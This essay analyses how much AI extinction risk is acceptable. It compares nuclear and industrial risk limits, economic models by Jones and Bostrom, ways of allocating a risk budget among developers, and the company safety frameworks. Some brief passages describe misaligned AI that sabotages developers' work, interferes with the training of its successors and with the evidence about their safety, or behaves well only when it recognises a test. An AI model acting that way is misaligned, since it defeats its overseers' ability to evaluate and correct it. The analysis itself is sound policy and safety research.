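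Other proposals for AI are more lenient. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, would have the United States, China and other countries halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue with a general-purpose model by showing a regulator that the model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% per year. That is 200 times Russell's figure for a meltdown, although the proposal describes it as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. A single model at this limit would carry a risk of 0.2% per century, and ten would together carry about 2%. Wasil and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as an example of a limit on a single developer's risk of causing widespread loss of control, but they do not say what period it covers.

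### Why the limits differ by ten orders of magnitude

The table below puts these limits together, with the most lenient yearly figures near the top.

| Limit | Event | Scope | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK criterion for large accidents | 50 or more deaths | One industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| UK limit for the public | Death of one person | One hazardous activity | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
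| US requirement for reactors | Core damage | One reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Loss of control of AI | One model | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Sample target | Human extinction from AI | The world | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | Death of one person | One hazardous activity | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| US goal, approximate | Death of one person | Reactor accidents | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |
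| Compton, as Buck reported | Global catastrophe | Atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million, once | 3 in a million |
| Russell | Human extinction from AI | The world | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| UK large-accident criterion, extended | Death of everyone | One industrial site | 1 in 830 billion | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| Kent, present lives only | Human extinction | One experiment or hazard | Far below 1 in 10^15 | Far below 1 in 10^13 |
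| Kent, with future lives | Human extinction | One experiment or hazard | Far below 1 in 10^22 | Far below 1 in 10^20 |

Kent's bound for people alive today is ten orders of magnitude stricter than the sample target. The sample target allows each person a yearly risk of 10 in a million, and Kent's bound allows about 5 in a million expected deaths a year in the whole world. These figures are nearly the same, so almost all of the gap comes from applying the limit to billions of people together instead of to each person. Counting future lives widens the gap by up to seven more orders of magnitude.

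The remaining differences are smaller. Some limits cover loss of control instead of extinction, and some, like the aviation rule, apply to each source of risk separately instead of to the world as a whole.

A limit on individual risk alone is hard to defend when the risk is extinction. Regulators use such limits for sites that endanger a small part of the population, and they add stricter ones when many people could die at once. Kent's bound has the opposite weakness, since it extends a rule about a handful of people to the whole species. Russell's range allows between 8 and 83 expected deaths a year, fewer than airline accidents caused in 2025, while the sample target allows 83,000 a year. By that measure, Russell's range is close to what people already accept from a useful industry, and the sample target would be justified only if AI brought far larger benefits than such an industry does.

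## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

Kent's and Russell's limits leave out what people might gain from AI. An economist would count those gains too, and accept more risk until the expected harm from a small increase in risk equals the expected benefit. Depending on the assumptions, the acceptable risk under this method can be far below 0.1% or above 90%.

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live. If AI goes well they will live L years longer, and if it goes badly they will die at once. At a risk of x they can expect (1 − x) × (40 + L) years, which is more than 40 whenever

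x < L/(40 + L).

For ten extra years, the limit is 10/50, or 20%. Someone who stood to gain only 15 days would break even at the sample target of 0.1%.

This rule treats all years as equally valuable, so it counts a coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately as a fair bet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that few people would take that bet. The table below compares the rule with two ways of giving less weight to later years. One raises the length of life to the power of 0.74, following a typical estimate from health economics that Bostrom uses. The other values each year 3% less than the year before.

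| Extra life if AI goes well | All years equal | Length to the power of 0.74 | 3% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 10 years | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 40 years | 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 1,360 years | 97% | 93% | 30% |

With the 3% discount, even an endless life would justify a risk of at most 30%, because the first 40 years account for 70% of its value.

### Jones on growth and extinction

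AI could also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. Jones says the 1% is made up.

Let g be the yearly growth rate with AI, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g but brings an expected loss of life worth δ × v years of consumption, so people should stop when v = g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, people should run the AI until v reaches 10.

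As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their well-being, so v rises. How quickly it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If γ is 3, they should stop at a 2% risk. If the AI's yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, below v's starting value of 6, and they should not run it at all.

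Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by faster growth for good. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
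| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling that rich people are already close to, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer life adds much more, because it gives people more years at a high standard of living and because a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

Jones mentions two reasons why the true limits may be lower. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden later extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. He corrected the extension in August 2025 because an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

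### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if AI is coming anyway, people can spend money to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an average American's life when writing safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending is effective. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

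In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify.

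The same model can be used to set a target, because below some level of risk, further spending costs more than it gains. In the main case, that level is a starting risk of about 0.24%, and Jones gives 0.1% as an example of a risk too small to spend money on. The ALARP principle is similar but requires more spending.

But the main case counts only people alive today. Jones also adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values a whole new life at twice the remaining life of an average adult, so this triples the value at stake. Spending rises to 29.5% of GDP, and the stopping point falls to about 0.08%, just below the sample target. With a thousand such generations, the stopping point would be about one in a million.

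### Bostrom's case against a long wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%.

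Waiting may be better still if the risk is falling. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die during each year of delay. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's wait lowers it by five points, and the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 1%, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model.

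He then adds a 3% discount rate, a diminishing value of extra years, and a life after AI that is twice as good. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is usually best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 4%. If safety work removes 99% of the risk every year, the figure is 0.6%. It is not worth waiting for the risk to fall to 0.1% in any of the cases in his table.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push AI development into less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban. He also says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

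His result also depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90% without it, he thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense, since most of them would still be alive when it ended. This makes narrow medical AI attractive, because it could reduce the number of people who die during a delay.

Older, sicker and poorer people have more reason to hurry. To gain ten extra years of life, someone with five years left would break even at a 67% risk of extinction, and a child with 75 years left at 12%. So no single limit serves everyone's interests, even if they all agree about the facts.

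In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's policy conclusions reckless. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's model mostly leaves out what people want.

Critics made similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a fuller view, and that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. His critic answered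 that governments do plan for the distant future, for example when they bury nuclear waste.

### If future generations count

Even a modest concern for later generations greatly changes the numbers. If humanity would otherwise last another H years with a stable population, the loss from extinction would be H years of life for each person now alive, instead of 40, and the limit would become L/(H + L).

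| Future that extinction would destroy | Limit if people today gain 10 years | Limit if they gain 1,360 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years (present people only) | 20% | 97% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 | 0.14% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 735,000 |

These figures assume that future people will have the same lives whether or not anyone launches AI now, perhaps because a later generation could build it more safely. Delay then loses very little. With a billion years at stake, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of humanity's future. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The last row is also open to Thorstad's objection that other dangers may prevent such a long future.

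Jones reaches the opposite result by assuming that refusing AI means never getting its benefits. If AI doubled the length of every future life, a utilitarian who valued all generations equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction, because a 50% chance of twice as much life is worth the same as the certainty of current lifespans. In his second model, the limit rises above 90% when he lowers the discount rate and assumes AI halves the death rate, but it falls towards zero if he lowers the discount rate and AI does not lengthen lives.

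Concern for the future can therefore support a very high limit on extinction risk if delay would lose the benefits of AI, or a very low one if delay would only postpone them. Postponement seems more realistic, because deciding not to launch a dangerous system in 2030 does not stop anyone from launching a safer one in 2060.

Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. If a successful AI would end those dangers, people should wait only while each year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 7% per century, or 0.07% per year. If safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.7%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) used this kind of model and found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for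 humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept a risk of extinction once in return for some benefit will have the same reason to accept it again, and ten gambles at 20% each would leave only an 11% chance of survival. A reader replied that success with AI could bring lasting safety, so there would be no further gambles. That may be true of a system that permanently ends the danger, but it doesn't justify running a similar risk with every new model.

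### Who may take the gamble

All these calculations assume that if a gamble is good for people on average, someone may take it on their behalf. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

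The case supports the argument about consent less than it seems to, because jumping the gap to save five minutes would be foolish even if the passengers agreed. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces expected life by almost five months. A better comparison is a surgeon who operates on a patient without asking because the odds are good. Most people would think this wrong even if the operation succeeded. Bostrom's own analogy also implies that consent matters, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery. He replied to a critic that his analysis can inform the decision no matter who makes it.

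Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but not everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people put others at risk every day without asking, for instance by driving to work or passing on the flu. But driving differs from a company taking a 5% risk with everyone's life, because the risk from one car journey is tiny, most drivers impose similar risks on each other, and governments set the rules of the road.

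Requiring consent affects whose attitude to risk sets the limit, but it does not produce a number, because a majority might accept a 5% risk or reject one of 0.01%. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If risk aversion (γ) is near 1 for the heads of AI companies and 3 for most of the public, the companies would accept a 35% risk in return for fast growth, while the public would accept at most 1.9%. Starr's factor of a thousand implies that someone who would freely accept a 20% risk would tolerate only 0.02% if others imposed it.

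### What would make 0.1% the right answer

Each method can produce the sample target if one premise changes far enough:

| Method | Result on the assumptions above | What would bring it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years, present people only | 20% for ten extra years | A gain of only 15 days |
| Jones, infinite consumption but no longer lives, γ = 2 | 7.1% | γ of about 13, or a discount rate, including mortality, of 0.014% a year instead of 2% |
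| Jones on spending, present people only | No spending below 0.24% | Counting future people equal to about 70% of the present population |
| Bostrom's basic timing model, risk falling by a tenth a year | Launch at 19% | Safety work that halves the risk every ten days |
| Waiting while other dangers continue | Launch at 0.7% | Other dangers of 1% per century instead of 7% |
| Ten extra years, weighed against a million-year future | 1 in 100,000 | A future of 10,000 years |

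The sample target of 0.1% is much too strict for people who care only about those now alive and expect AI to bring large gains in health. To accept it, they would have to believe that AI offers almost nothing or that safety work is improbably fast. The target is too lenient for people who expect humanity to have a long future and think the benefits of AI can wait. It suits a middle position, such as giving future generations equal weight but expecting humanity's future to be only about as long as the history of farming.

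## Dividing a total among developers, models and years

If the world's governments adopted the sample target of 0.1% per century, a company with a new model still wouldn't know whether it may release it. The target limits the total risk from all developers over a hundred years, so somebody has to decide how much of the 0.1% this one release may use.

### From a century to one release

The simplest rule is equal shares. If five developers each release four models a year for a century, they will release 2,000 models. Each developer gets 0.02% for the century, or 1 in 500,000 per year, and each model gets a quarter of that yearly share:

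0.1% ÷ (5 × 4 × 100) = 0.00005%, or 1 in 2 million.

With 8.3 billion people alive, a model exactly at this limit would still cause about 4,150 expected deaths. The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Releases that share the total | Limit per release |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, four models a year, 100 years | 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ten developers instead of five | 4,000 | 1 in 4 million |
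| Half the total held back for harms that no single release causes | 2,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| All the danger falls in the first ten years | 200 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Only one release in a hundred could cause extinction | 20 | 1 in 20,000 |

In an online discussion about pausing AI, one commenter suggested that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series. That is 200 times the equal share. Ten such models would use up the century's allowance, and 2,000 would carry a total risk of about 18%. The commenter meant major new generations, not routine releases, and would have been content with a pause after GPT-5's release. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and kept developing new models. The commenter argued partly that AI could reduce other dangers, but conceded that this might take a few more GPTs, each with its own 1 in 10,000 risk. Another participant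 called the figure "wild" because it meant 800,000 expected deaths per model.

### Where the sum breaks down

Adding up the risks of separate releases gives the maximum total risk. The actual total is lower if the risks overlap. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and there is a 0.1% chance that the method has a flaw that turns any sufficiently capable model against people. Each of the 2,000 models then carries a 0.1% risk, which is 2,000 times its share of the target. The total risk is still 0.1%, because all the models would have the same flaw. A regulator who enforced the limit per release would ban every model, even though the total risk met the target.

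Shared mistakes in testing can make the total risk much higher than developers report. Suppose all five developers rely on the same safety test, there is a 1% chance that the test is worthless, and the risk over the century without a working test is 10%. The chance that the test is worthless then adds 0.1 percentage points to the total, even if every developer honestly reports that its models passed.

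Equal shares would also give a small model for transcribing speech the same allowance as a system that could run an army. If only 20 of the 2,000 releases could cause extinction, each of those could have a hundred times the equal share without breaking the target. But somebody would have to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Developers could also exploit the way the regulator counts models, for example by calling each small update a new release to get another allowance.

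Some of the most dangerous models may never be released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes a model that appears to be more powerful than any Anthropic had released, and that the company planned to keep to itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November, announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If a risk allowance is counted in releases, such a pause uses none of it, but the company may still use its newest models internally. A limit has to cover internal use as well, because a misaligned system inside an AI company could, as Anthropic's own policy describes, interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

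If five more developers appear after the regulator has given out the whole 0.1%, it must either double the total or halve the existing companies' shares. The regulator could reserve some of the total for newcomers, but nobody knows how many developers there will be in 2080.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer limit the risk, because it cannot recall the copies. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If a leaked model adds a risk of 1 in 2 million every year for 80 years, the total is 1 in 25,000, or eighty times the model's share. A regulator would also have to decide whether the risk from a stolen model counts against the thief or against the company that failed to protect it.

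Some harms would come from many systems acting together, and no developer's estimate would include them. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a 2025 expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that discussions usually focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them collectively. They think it will be hard to work out the total, to tell how much of it each system contributes, and to foresee how systems might interact. Until someone can do this, a regulator can at best hold back part of the total for these harms, as in the third row of the table, and would have to guess how large that part should be.

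### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Even with a perfect division, a company couldn't check whether its model stayed within the limit, because no test can distinguish a 1 in 3 million risk of causing extinction from a 1 in 1 million risk. Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

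Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compare the two approaches in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In principle, they prefer risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, because people care about harm and a model's abilities are only a proxy for it. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after learning how large it is. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates.

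A third kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a poor guide to danger, so the paper proposes using it only to select models for closer examination.

The paper recommends setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Suppose a regulator lets a model raise the annual chance of an engineered pandemic by at most 1 in 100,000, and assessors expect one serious attempt to cause one every ten years. The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points, since 0.1 attempts per year × 0.01% = 0.001% per year, or 1 in 100,000. The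 assessors then judge how much help with laboratory work would raise the chance of success by that amount, and the company tests whether its model can give that much help.

This doesn't remove the uncertainty. If there is actually one attempt a year, the allowed increase in success is ten times too high. But the assessors can make the estimate publicly, before any company has a finished model and a launch date, and they can correct it for all companies at once.

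Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. They leave whoever sets a threshold to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

### What AI companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these by capability or by estimated risk. Most have followed the paper's advice to set capability thresholds, but they have not published the limit on the probability of catastrophe from which it recommends deriving them.

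In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies on safety, found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud that set quantitative limits on the risk that AI escapes control or pursues the wrong goals. xAI had numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, but the institute did not count these as such a plan. Google DeepMind had updated its framework that September to cover harmful manipulation and say more about misalignment, in which AI systems have goals their developers did not intend. The framework uses capability thresholds, and the company commits to pausing if its safeguards cannot manage the risk adequately.

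Anthropic once came closer to an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company listed as current on 2 December 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because the overall risk depends on many developers and, if one paused, the most careless could set the pace.

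The policy gives numbers for capabilities but not for the chance of catastrophe. One threshold is met if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, or if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. For systems that might sabotage their developers' work, the policy recommends "a strong argument" that they will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, but it does not specify how large an increase would be substantial.

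Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it promises to match their safeguards or delay until it can. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when the total risk is highest. Anthropic says it might still pause in that case.

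In that situation, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems would cause anyway. Dividing a total risk this way can be very misleading. Suppose five companies are about to build the same kind of system, and a flaw in their common method gives a 10% chance of extinction as soon as any one of them succeeds. If one company withdraws, the risk is still 10%, so each can truthfully put its marginal risk at zero. The five marginal risks therefore add up to zero, although the total risk is 10%.

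Anthropic's rules offer some protection against this. The company must report the absolute risk from its models as well as the marginal risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make the argument visible but still allow Anthropic to act on it.

When Anthropic introduced its regular risk reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but it has so far given its overall ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low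 but higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low", a change Axios attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with a chain of claims that various failures are "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these claims would have implied a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because it was less certain of them. He agrees with the rating but thinks several of the claims are weak.

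A change from "very low" to "low" shows that the risk rose, but not how large it is. "Low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and the sample target allows a whole developer only 1 in 5,000 per century. If five companies each reported a "low" risk, nobody could add the five risks together to check whether the total was within the world's limit.

OpenAI also states its standard in words rather than numbers. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this standard to a few tracked areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A capability threshold can thus lead a company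 to issue a warning within days of its tests, which an estimate of extinction risk could hardly do.

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Capability thresholds are easier to use than risk estimates, but companies can also revise them. Anthropic changed the wording of at least one capability threshold in April, May and July 2026. Under the July wording, automated research does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. There may be good reasons for each of these changes, but Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold and seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold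 or find a way round it. He also expects companies to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold. He therefore takes the documents that set the thresholds "seriously" but no longer "literally".

The law has not supplied the missing number. GovAI notes that California's and New York's AI laws and the EU's AI Act built on company frameworks. Under the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for meeting both.

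### Who should set the number

If each company decides what risk is acceptable, the people who profit from a release also set its risk limit. Few experts seem to want this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, on 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. They generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay within the limits.

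The experts did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or on how many thresholds there should be. The survey did not include a direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and according to the survey paper, the questions may have suggested that they were. Most invitations went to a network of policy experts at the OECD, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

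Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. Caputo and colleagues call it an important political question that governments are currently leaving to the companies. (Schuett is an author of both works as well as the survey, so their similar conclusions are not fully independent.)

The Oxford meeting proposed a common set of risk tiers, such as "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Each tier would cover a range of expected harm and specify the safeguards required, and developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. If every company used the same tiers, a regulator could at least compare their reports and begin to add them up. Caputo and colleagues think this could work well for cyberattacks, where there is a long record of incidents and small harms will probably come before large ones. But they find the severity of a loss of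 control hard to estimate, and suggest using representative scenarios when harm can't be quantified. Shared tiers would therefore work least well for loss of control, the risk for which an extinction target most needs them.

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgment, but so far only under terms the company sets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. Even a fully independent reviewer needs a limit to compare the risk with.

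Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the lack of such a limit is itself harmful. Where the public has not agreed on an acceptable risk, they say, AI companies and safety organisations use their own judgment, and fear of losing a race with China then pushes the accepted risk up. Chauncey Starr, whose work on voluntary and imposed risks influenced later regulation, thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether it is worth taking. Starr also proposed numerical limits for nuclear power during the Cold War, including an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, so an arms race doesn't make public limits impossible.

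Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with the military use of AI, and they regard talk of existential risk as speculative and part of the problem. People who set extinction targets would reject that view. But the competitor clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI look a lot like the loosening that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, and Anthropic rewrote its policy after their paper appeared.

The companies' argument still has some merit. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build superhuman AI first, and the careful one would run a 2% risk of extinction and the careless one 10%. The total risk is then 6%. If the careful developer drops out, it rises to 10%. So a rule that held only the careful developer to its share of 0.1% would make everyone less safe. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop.

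A limit that applied to both developers would remove this excuse. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would go further by basing that decision on a numerical limit, but the limit applies to each model and does not cap the total.

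## What evidence could show that a target has been met

Under the proposed treaty, a developer would have to show a regulator that its model's risk was below the limit. An airline can point to its safety record. The equivalent evidence for extinction risk would be a long period with powerful AI and no catastrophe.

### How long a clean record would have to be

If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without extinction is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n such years, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The sample target averages 1 in 100,000 per year, so demonstrating it this way would take about 300,000 years. Thirty years without extinction would show only that the yearly risk is below about 10%. These figures assume a constant risk, but developers keep replacing their systems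 with more capable ones.

Engineers faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

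Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

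They also calculate how confident a clean record should make someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After a time T without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is T/(T + t), so the system has only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure. By this formula, we would need 99,900 years without an AI catastrophe to be 99.9% sure of avoiding one in the next century. Few people start with no opinion, but when the record is short, nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed beforehand, and they need some other justification for that belief.

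A developer's success with earlier models is weak evidence. If a method has produced n safe systems in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be safe. This is about 92% after ten successes and reaches 99.9% only after 998. Both figures assume that the new system is similar to the old ones.

AI developers can at least test quickly. A million copies of a model running in parallel would accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours of testing in about fourteen months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recognise that faster computers have made far longer tests possible since their original paper, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test conditions are realistic and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. Both doubts are serious for AI, because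 ordinary use will rarely give a model a real opportunity to seize power, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during it.

### Fault trees and layers of protection

Engineers can also estimate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of its causes. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards. An OR gate joins causes that would each produce the accident alone, and their probabilities roughly add up. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the first systematic use of such methods in the nuclear industry to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

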